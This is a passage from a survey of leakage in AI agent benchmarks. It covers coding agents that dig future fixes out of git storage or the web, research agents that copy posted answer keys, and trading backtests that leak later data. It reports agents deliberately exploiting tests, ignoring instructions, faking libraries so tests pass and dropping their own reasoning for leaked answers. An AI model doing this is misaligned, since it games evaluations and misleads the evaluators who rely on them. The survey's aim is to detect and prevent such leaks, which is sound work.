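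The instruction worked here because a coding agent can follow it by not opening a web page. Telling forecasters to ignore later events failed because they had already read about those events and could not forget them. Ludwig and colleagues still regard the prompt as a supplement to sealing the machine. Agents broke the instruction in about a tenth of runs, and a different model might obey it less.

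### Newer models, and agents with nothing to find

Cursor concluded that newer and more capable models retrieve fixes more often. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the sealed setup, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro. This trend did not continue. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined passing runs on the original SWE-bench Pro at Scale AI. They counted a task as a violation if the evidence showed that the agent had deliberately exploited the test in at least one run.

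| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates cover only tasks that the models passed. If a model stops retrieving a fix and fails the task as a result, that task is no longer counted, which makes the model's violation rate look better. Luo and colleagues checked this for Fable 5.1. Its predecessor had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the change in which tasks counted explains only a small part of the fall. Some of the differences may also come from the setup, because the models did not all have the same network access or repository history.

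Gui studied what agents do when the fix is unavailable. The 20 tasks came from three large projects (the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM) and were not part of any public benchmark. The machine had no network and no later commits, and agents could read files but not change them. Nearly all of the eight models still looked for the answer in at least some of their three runs per task, including MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a successor to the model that Xiaomi had checked. They searched the repository's history first, then git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. The two tasks on which no model looked for the answer were trivial, such as correcting an email address in a copyright notice.

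Gui interprets the searching as a habit that models learned from training on leaky repositories. The experiments at Xiaomi and Alibaba show that training can produce such a habit, but Gui had no access to these models' training and so could not test the explanation on them. Some of the commands Gui counts are also ambiguous, because an engineer might list installed libraries for ordinary reasons.

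Gui also tested a ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a baseline. It didn't try to retrieve the fix on 19 of the 20 tasks, and on the other it only looked at installed packages, which that task required. Gui takes this as a sign that Anthropic has solved the problem in its recent models. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model retrieved fixes in most of its runs. The two studies gave it different tasks, prompts and tools, and Cursor let it use the web. Good behaviour in one setup evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, so evaluators need to examine runs from their own setup.

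### Programs newer than the bug

A test machine can reveal later information even if its repository contains none. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing data. The agent could not reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, because that version was from after the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem, and began searching for the fix.

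From that copy of jq, the agent could learn only that a fix existed. An installed library released after the as-of date can contain the fix itself, since many libraries include their source code. Package registries pose the same risk on a larger scale because they usually offer every release of a project, including the first one with the fix. Limiting the agent to approved registries therefore does not keep later code out unless those registries also hide releases from after t0, as a point-in-time database hides later rows.

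Old information can also reveal an answer. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) found five runs in which the agent had opened an earlier commit to a file that the real fix later changed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that this is a particular risk with regressions, which are bugs that return after an earlier repair. Seeing the earlier commit may make the task easier than its makers intended, but the commit is not future information, because the original developer could have read it too.

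### The controls and what they cost

Deleting everything after the base commit and keeping the earlier history preserves more realism than any other control, but it requires a reliable check that no later commits remain. *Code Isn't Memory* describes a script that searches git's storage after the clean-up and cancels the run if it finds any. The script cancelled 12 runs for this reason.

Cursor, CAIS and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* instead replace the whole history with a single commit. This is simpler and leaves less room for error, but the agent can no longer see when a line changed or what reason the developer gave, which engineers often use to trace a bug. The loss matters most for regressions, where the earlier repair may be the best clue. Cursor and CAIS restore the original history before running the tests, in case a test depends on it.

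Forbidding the commands that display history makes the task even less realistic. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans these commands along with web access, and marks a successful run as failed if its record contains one of the commands. An agent that looks up an old commit for a good reason therefore fails, just as one that copies the fix does.

Evaluators differ more on how much network access to allow. CAIS blocks GitHub's addresses and leaves the rest of the web open, so the agent can still read documentation. But copies of public code and benchmarks exist elsewhere, and one of Cursor's agents found a page that reproduced SWE-bench's hidden tests and solutions. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with three of their own repairs. After they blocked the route an agent had used, the information remained available by another. They now test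 each repair by repeating the old exploit and then letting fresh agents attempt the task.

An approved list is safer because it blocks everything it doesn't name. Cursor's list contains only package registries, so the agent can't reach online documentation, programmers' forums or anything the issue links to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that some issues include links or images that an agent needs to fully understand the problem.

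In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues let agents connect only to the server that runs the model. When the network was open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the project under repair. With the network closed, some agents that could not download a library made a fake one outside the project's own files, and the tests accepted it. The benchmark therefore copies only the agent's changes to the project onto a fresh machine and runs the tests there.

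Installing every package at its version from t0 gives the agent the same software that the original developer had, but old software can be hard to run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network, no history from after the issue and packages installed to each task's specification. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably, typically because their tests need the network or their package versions conflict. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Dan and colleagues found that two of the programs they used to run agents would not install on some older machines until they had updated a few system packages. Each update brings in software from after t0, so someone has to judge whether it could reveal the fix.

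Tighter controls don't always lower published scores, because maintainers tend to repair other faults at the same time. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, far above the 73.0% that Opus 4.8 reached in Cursor's sealed setup. Opus 5 is a newer model, but Dan and colleagues also repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89, many of which had rejected correct solutions. A rival repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, shows the effect of the leaks more directly. Blocking them turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

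Sealing the machine also does not prevent memory leakage. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects and their fixes were public before the models were trained, so part of the 99.4% may be recall. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, judges found successful shortcuts in 24% to 34% of runs under the ordinary prompt, even with the network off and the later commits removed. Most of these shortcuts presumably came from memory.

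Jain prefers tasks from private repositories, such as those in Cursor's own benchmark. Their fixes were never public, so the agent can use the web and the project's earlier history as it would in real work. But outsiders cannot inspect these tasks and have to trust a company that also sells one of the models being tested.

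## Research agents that find the test's published answers

Evaluators often post a test's questions and answers online so that others can use and check them. A research agent with a browser may then open a page that lists both, even if its model finished training before anyone wrote the test.

The agent must not see the test's answer key or anything derived from it. Skill at finding answer keys is of little use to ordinary users, because few of their questions have one. The facts behind the test questions may be decades old, so the natural as-of date is the day before the test came out.

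### Copies of the test in search results

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They define it as a search returning clues to an answer that come from the test itself. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three tests that evaluators also use for models without web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The agents answered each GPQA question four times.

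The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved. They counted an answer as contaminated if a page's address contained both "huggingface" and the test's name. (Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets.)

| Contaminated answers (%) | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

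Users have to request access to the official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face, but other people had uploaded copies that anyone could open. In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in one of these open copies, and switched to it.

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues repeated them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since they make up only 3.4% of HLE, the leak raised the overall score by about half a point at most. Han and colleagues argue that small leaks can decide rankings on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that lead, but it could affect the ranking of models with closer scores.

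The check missed copies on other websites. To look for their effect, the researchers limited searches to pages from before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, as they would if agents had been using later copies and discussions of the tests. But Perplexity's date filter relies on incomplete page data, so it may also have removed ordinary pages that the agents needed.

Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a software update could let these agents read them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) used a language model to help inspect the logs of their agent tests, and found that some agents deliberately searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

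### From a suspicious address to a posted answer

A Hugging Face address does not establish that the agent saw an answer, because a dataset's questions and answers may be on different pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
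| Benchmark metadata | An address that suggests a test or question bank | Matching the address against a list of sites and keywords |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Longest run of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | A language model checks for the exact question paired with the answer |

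They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba that exposes every step of its work, on five sets of medical questions and 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. Their published counts give these shares:

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address (%) | Explicit answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 24.3 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 3.0 |
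| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.7 |
| HLE (subset) | 149 | 48.3 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.9 |

The middle column greatly overstates the problem. The list of keywords includes "question", "quiz" and "test", so it probably flagged many pages unrelated to the benchmark. Retrieving a suspicious address did not reliably help the agent, which was more accurate on the flagged questions in four benchmarks and less accurate in the other two.

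Explicit answers helped the agent. On MedMCQA, it got about 95% of questions right when it had retrieved a leaked answer, compared with 84% when it had retrieved only a suspicious web address. If the two groups of questions are equally difficult, the leaked answers raised the overall score by about 2.5 points. In one run on MedQA, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer.

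The abstract's main figure, that contamination can inflate performance "by up to 4%", has weaker support. It matches the gap on the HLE subset between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions with no suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and getting all three wrong would have lowered its score by two points. With so few questions, the rest of the gap could easily be due to chance or a difference in difficulty.

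A high leakage rate does not necessarily inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

Many of these questions come from medical exams, and exam-preparation websites may have published them before they became part of a benchmark. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release would not remove those copies. The search company Valyu's research agent, which uses curated sources, retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose questions are based on abstracts in the medical database PubMed, it retrieved leaked answers for 65 or 78 (the paper gives both figures). Finding the original study is good research but does not show much about the agent's ability to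 reason from medical evidence, so whether it is a fault depends on the ability being tested.

### BrowseComp and its corrected scores

Unlike HLE and the medical exams, BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, was designed to test searching. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers started each of its 1,266 questions from a known fact and added clues until only that fact fitted them all. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. The resulting questions are easy to mark but hard to answer, so a leaked answer key saves the agent a great deal of work.

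In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) audited five openly available agents on BrowseComp. They counted a run as leaking if it requested benchmark-related pages and a language model confirmed that the content closely matched the question. They then blocked access to those pages and measured accuracy again.

| Agent | Leaking runs (%) | Accuracy on those questions, unblocked → blocked (%) | Fall in overall score (points) |
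|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 → 46.5 | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 → 75.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 → 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 → 76.2 | 0.1 |

The overall score falls by roughly the leakage rate multiplied by the fall in accuracy on the affected questions. Agents-A1 and XYZ-Aquila-mini had similar leakage rates, but the Agents-A1 score fell nearly twice as much because it could solve fewer of those questions without the leak. Before blocking, Agents-A1 scored 63.4% and Apodex-mini 64.2%. Blocking widened that gap to almost six points.

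Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally gave a BrowseComp score of 83.97% for the model working as a single agent. In March 2026, an improved detection system flagged three more runs in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score to 83.73%. In a setup where a lead agent delegates to others, the system flagged 11 runs. This time Anthropic reran those questions with an extended blocklist. The model still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

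Anthropic marked nine of Claude Sonnet 4.6's single-agent answers as wrong, lowering the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. When Anthropic reran 11 questions in the multi-agent setup, only five answers were still right.

Repeating the question is the fairer correction, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway. Marking the answer wrong takes less work and gives a lower limit on the score, at least for the cases the evaluator has found. The leakage counts include only cases that the earlier detection system had missed, so they do not measure the total rate of leakage.

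### Blocklists and protected answers

A blocklist stops the agent from opening certain addresses. Pang and colleagues block known hosts of benchmarks and any address containing a benchmark's name, and apply the same rules to the agent's search queries and results. Anthropic published its list of 27 patterns for HLE. Some cover whole websites, including Hugging Face and the study site Course Hero, while others cover a single page, such as a post on X or a discussion on the forum Hacker News.

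Those single-page entries show the main weakness of a blocklist, which is that somebody has to find a leak before blocking it. The list does not cover a new copy under an unfamiliar name, or a blog post that works through one of the questions. It can also block too much. An agent may need Hugging Face for legitimate research, and the pattern "hf.co", a short address for the site, also matches any domain ending in "hf.com".

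Anthropic therefore adds a second check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every HLE transcript, people review the ones it flags, and confirmed cases count as wrong. Reviewing transcripts can catch leaks that no list covers, but it misses others. A later version of Anthropic's check found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In a small sample, the language-model check by Wang, Zhang and colleagues caught 83% of the explicit answers that people had found.

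Protecting the answers at their source does not always work. Many datasets contain a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers recognise the file and leave it out of training. The string does not stop a browsing agent from reading the answers, and Han and colleagues found that some people had removed it from their copies. Gating a dataset also fails once someone with access uploads the file elsewhere.

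*HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 423 questions in several languages, comes in encoded form with a decoding key, so an ordinary search will not turn up readable answers by accident. But anyone can get the key and post a decoded copy, and Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption themselves.

Keeping the whole test private is safer, but outsiders cannot check it, as with Cursor's coding tasks. Publishing the agents' transcripts can also reveal a private test. Pang and colleagues found agents reading the solutions of earlier agents. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread a test's contents, but they released their own complete logs so that others could audit the results. Evaluators could reduce this conflict by sharing the logs privately with auditors.

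### A fixed collection of documents

An evaluator can choose which pages the agent may search, instead of trying to block every page that contains the test's answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of BrowseComp's questions.

BrowseComp supplies answers but not the pages that support them. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find evidence on the web for every clue. o3 failed for 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download all the cited pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for missing evidence, and 830 questions passed. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler queries and added pages that Google returned for them as distractors.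 The average question has about six documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

Every agent now searches the same documents, so an evaluator can measure the effects of the model and the search engine separately. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, a standard search method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer method that matches meanings. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% when it had to search with the newer method and 93.5% when it received all the evidence directly, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence.

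The collection is less realistic than the live web. It leaves out a third of BrowseComp, including questions for which neither o3 nor the students could assemble the evidence, and those may be the hardest. Because the team built it around known answers, it also lacks most of the web's irrelevant material. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding general web pages, which made the collection nearly a hundred times larger. With the better search method, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1's from 10.4% to 8.3%. The search methods ranked in the same order, but these were two of the weakest agents in the study, so stronger ones might respond differently.

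*CORE* (2026) uses a later version that pairs the BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the benchmark. This is closer to real search, but the collection may lack the evidence for some questions. Any collection gathered after the test's release may also contain copies of the test or discussions of it. The evaluator has to check for these, but only once, because the documents do not change.

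### Searching, or confirming a memory

Even with a clean collection, an agent may already remember the answer and use the search engine only to confirm it. This problem is separate from finding an answer key. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates it with three experiments on existing tests.

The researchers first tested the models without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the other models tested also answered a substantial share. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of questions without retrieval, although a group of smaller open models averaged only 1.5%. These answers may come from leaked test data or from broad knowledge of the world, and a test without tools can't distinguish the two.

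Next, they let agents search BrowseComp-Plus after removing every document that supported the right answer. The agents scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% for the same models without tools. The researchers conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and lose confidence when confirmation is missing. But an agent that relied entirely on evidence would also fail in this experiment, and the remaining documents were distractors chosen to resemble the evidence. The result shows that fruitless searching can stop agents from giving answers they know, but it is weak evidence about how they use search when supporting documents are available.

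In the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from something it had retrieved. This fits the researchers' explanation, though human investigators also form a guess and then test it.

Their benchmark gives a cleaner separation by asking about things the models are unlikely to know. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. The facts come from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and lists of software flaws, and the team excluded widely reported events. Reviewers discarded a question if they could replace all its recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

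Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. The new questions do not seem to be harder, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. Much of the drop is therefore probably because the models could no longer rely on remembered answers. Some of it could also be because BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, while the new test's answers have not had time to.

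The ranking changed less than the scores. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but overtook five models on the new test, including GLM 5.1, which had beaten it by 17 points. But across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. An older test still seems to give some indication of which agents search well.

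New questions protect a test only for a limited time. The LiveBrowseComp dataset is on Hugging Face, where a browsing agent might find it, and later models may learn the facts in training. Encoding the dataset, as *HyperBrowseComp* did, reduces the first risk but not the second. *HyperBrowseComp* also tried its questions on seven models without internet access and removed 77 that the models could answer, but later models may be able to answer some of the rest. Evaluators can keep writing new questions, but scores from different rounds are hard to compare unless they retest the older agents.

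## Trading agents tested on past markets

Memory also complicates tests of trading agents, because a model's training data include many reports of how share prices moved. These agents also get prices and news through tools, and a mistake in what the tools supply can show them news published after the simulated date. A profit in a backtest can therefore come from memory leakage, tool leakage, a rising market or luck, as well as from skill.

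### How later information enters a trading backtest

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes a backtest in which agents trade the shares of 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. After every fifth trading day, a program collects the data, writes a prompt and asks the model which shares to buy or sell. It fills the orders at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs. Later information can get in at every stage:

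| Stage | What the agent gets | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| List of companies | The shares it may trade | The list contains today's winners |
| Prices | Returns over the past day, week and month | A dating error includes the next day's return |
| Computed features | For example, the price relative to its 200-day average | The calculation includes later prices |
| News | Up to three headlines per company from the past 72 hours | The program matches headlines to prices by date and ignores the time |
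| Execution | A price for each order | The agent trades at a price from before the news came out |

Wang's own backtest has the first of these faults, because its list consists of 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

Matching headlines to prices by calendar date is an easily overlooked error that can let a simulated trader act on news before it is published. If a company announces its results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, the backtest pairs the announcement with that day's 16:00 price and lets the trader buy at that price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad earnings news. With headlines matched by date and trades running from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0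 basis points per trade in 2026. With headlines matched by the minute and trades starting at the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for all of the apparent profit, at 103.0 basis points each.

The size of the error also depends on the execution price. In another experiment, Wang showed agents the evening's headlines before each decision but still filled their orders at the next opening price. Their returns did not improve measurably (average change −1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −4.4 to 1.9), because the opening price already reflected the news.

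None of these controls affects what the model remembers. Developers often try to address this with an instruction in the prompt. The prompt in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) includes "do not use any knowledge about events after" the as-of date, but similar instructions did not work for the forecasting models described earlier.

### Published agents, tested again

Several research teams have reported trading agents with very high returns. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five of these agents on periods before and after October 2023, the training cutoff of the agents' model, GPT-4o. They chose two half-years with similar market gains, 13.79% in the middle of 2021 and 13.35% in the second half of 2024. All five agents did much worse in the later period. Their total returns fell by 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem), so a 20% return in 2021 would have become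 about 6% to 10% in 2024. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%.

Li, Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to memory, but their comparison can't establish the cause. Two periods with the same overall rise can differ in which shares rose and how steadily. Luck also matters, since Wang found that two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only the random seed differed.

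Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, object to any simple comparison of scores before and after a cutoff. Four leading models failed this check even though all the questions had resolved after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorised the answers. Even without leakage, a model's forecasts get worse as its knowledge goes out of date. GPT-4o's knowledge was about a year old in the second half of 2024, which may explain part of the agents' decline. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest alone can't separate this effect from leakage and skill. The evaluator needs outside information, such as a matched comparison known to be free of leakage, or a known cutoff, which allows a measurement right at that date. They found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged.

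In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER, a backtesting system that uses only data from before each test window and includes companies that later left the stock exchange. They first used it to rerun FinMem on four shares over the same six months, starting in October 2022, for which its developers had reported success.

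| Total return (%) | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as first reported | 61.8 | 36.4 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 | 32.5 | 2.8 | −7.1 |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3 | 16.2 | −20.1 | 12.8 |
| Buying the share and holding it | −20.5 | 43.1 | −13.3 | 21.2 |

Both reruns earned less than the published figure on every share. They still beat simply holding the share for Tesla, but not for Netflix or Microsoft. The gap may have several causes, because Li, Kim and colleagues had to choose details, such as trading fees, that the earlier studies had left out.

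They then tested agents over two decades and on shares not chosen for being well known. On randomly selected companies, buying and holding returned an average of 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. On companies whose shares had recently risen most, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%) but had a much lower Sharpe ratio (0.10 against 0.38).

These results are good evidence that short tests on a few famous shares overstated how well the agents trade. They provide little evidence about memory leakage. Most of the two decades fell before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the agents had plenty of opportunity to profit from anything they remembered. Their poor results suggest that knowing about a period doesn't automatically make an agent trade well in it.

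Wang found the same with newer models. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. The model's ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. But showing the model the companies' real names, instead of code names such as S01, did not improve its forecasts. In 43 pairs of trading runs, the runs with real names returned an average of 1.3 percentage points more than those without, mainly because the agents took more market risk. An evaluator therefore has to establish both that a model has memorized an outcome and that this affects its decisions.

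### Detecting memory leakage

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) base their tests on events that nobody could have predicted from the information the model is given. Suppose a model reads a company's conference call from September 2019 and lists the risks for the coming year. If it names COVID-19, it must have used later knowledge, because the disease had no name then and nothing in the call pointed to it. Sarkar and Vafa found signs of lookahead leakage both in predicting companies' risks from such calls and in predicting election winners from candidates' biographies.

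An outcome can be written as Y = μ(X) + ε, where μ(X) is the best prediction from the information X available at the time and ε is the surprise. A forecast based only on X can't be correlated with ε, so any correlation reveals leakage.

This test needs no access to the training data and no exact cutoff. Its weakness is that it depends on the tested events having been unpredictable. Naming COVID-19 in a forecast dated September 2019 would show that the model had later information, but a model that lists "a pandemic" might be repeating a standard warning. Similarly, a biography may contain real clues about who will win an election. A model may also pass the test and still have memorized events that were not tested.

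Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately for each company and day. They give the model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They then read off the probability it assigns to each word and calculate what they call its lookahead propensity:

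LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by about 318% the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only Kodak's name, symbol and the date of the rise, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

From 2012 to 2023, roughly 23% of company-days had a LAP of at least 0.95. Llama's training data end in December 2023, and the highest LAP in 7,806 queries for 2024 was below 0.0001. This drop is good evidence that LAP measures exposure in training, because a general tendency to guess would have continued into 2024.

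To find out whether the memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the model rate news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a share. They then estimated how the next day's return depends on that rating, f:

return = β₁ × f + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (f × LAP) + error

A positive β₃ means that the ratings predict returns better on days the model has memorized. β₃ was positive and highly significant up to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the link between rating and return by about 32%. For forecasts of companies' investment spending based on their conference calls, the figure was about 12%.

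The test can detect leakage but does not measure how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from it. It also assumes that, without leakage, the ratings would work equally well on remembered and forgotten days. That may not be true, because models probably remember dramatic days best, and a correctly read headline is more useful on those days even without memory. In 2024, β₃ was no longer significant, as expected if memory explained the earlier effect, but LAP was so close to zero every day that the regression had almost no variation in LAP from which to estimate an effect.

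Li, Zeng and colleagues checked whether agents respond to the data they are given, whereas the previous two tests look for later knowledge in a forecast. They altered the prices, news and indicators in the prompt, and between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent reciting a remembered outcome would repeat its prediction, but so would one that usually recommends holding a share, or one that relies on an input the researchers hadn't changed. Repeating the experiment on dates after the cutoff would help separate these explanations.

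Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) lists several such models, including ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. This approach prevents memory leakage if the text is dated correctly, but Gao and colleagues note that training is expensive and limits the researcher to one kind of model. Testing such a model also can't show how a commercial model would perform.

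### A formal definition of freedom from lookahead

Leaks in a backtest's data are easier to define precisely than leaks in a model's memory. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, borrows a definition from computer security. A program satisfies non-interference if changing its secret inputs can never change its public outputs. In a backtest, the secret inputs are everything that becomes available after t0, and the public output is the decision at t0.

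Let D and D′ be two versions of the complete data, each item stamped with the time it became available. Write D ≈ D′ at t0 if the two versions are identical in every item available by t0. They may differ in any way after that. A backtest is free of lookahead if, for every date t0 and every such pair:

D ≈ D′ at t0 implies decision(D, t0) = decision(D′, t0)

With everything up to t0 held fixed, in other words, no change to later data may change the decision.

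In an invented example of a backtest that fails, the rule is to buy a share if its price is below its average. Before the simulation starts, the program divides every price by the mean of the whole series to put different shares on the same scale. It then buys when the scaled price is below 1. The as-of date is Wednesday evening, but the mean includes later prices.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Mean of all five days | Wednesday's scaled price | Decision |
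|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 100 | 104 | 108 | 120 | 128 | 112 | 108/112 = 0.96 | Buy |
| Later prices altered | 100 | 104 | 108 | 96 | 92 | 100 | 108/100 = 1.08 | Don't buy |

The two versions are identical up to Wednesday, but the decisions differ, so the backtest has lookahead. The leak is also profitable, because the rule buys when later prices are high enough to raise the mean. If a language model received only the number 0.96, Thursday's price would not appear in its prompt, and nobody reading the prompt would notice anything wrong. The correct program uses the mean up to Wednesday, which is 104. The scaled price is then 1.04 in both versions, and the rule doesn't buy in either.

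### Altering the later data

To test for leaks under this definition, the evaluator picks a date, replaces everything that became available after it with random values, reruns the backtest and compares the agent's decisions up to that date. If a decision differs and nothing else has changed, later data must have leaked into it. The evaluator can then trace the leak by restoring the altered items a few at a time.

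A pass proves much less, because it covers one date and one alteration. Suppose the evaluator had changed Thursday's and Friday's prices to 116 and 122. The mean would have been 110 and the scaled price 0.98, so the decision would still have been to buy and the faulty program would have passed. Fonseca planted leaks in 33 small data-processing programs and found that a test of this kind missed 18 of them. Some of the missed leaks affected only dates the test had not sampled, and others needed a larger change to alter the decision. Fonseca designed the leaks to be hard to detect, so the miss rate for ordinary mistakes may be lower.

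Comparing the prompts as well as the decisions makes the test much more sensitive. In the example, the scaled price changes from 0.96 to 0.98 even though the decision stays the same.

It also avoids a difficulty with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. The same agent may buy on one run and hold on the next with identical data, so a changed decision does not prove a leak. Setting the model to always choose the most probable word helps, but Gao and colleagues note that small variations can remain when a computer processes many requests together. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run each version many times and compare how often the agent buys. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require nearly 400 runs of each version.

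Wang removes the randomness by replaying the model's recorded replies instead of calling the model again, so the portfolio develops exactly as it did in the original run. The program also replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random values. Every prompt up to that day must then match the original byte for byte.

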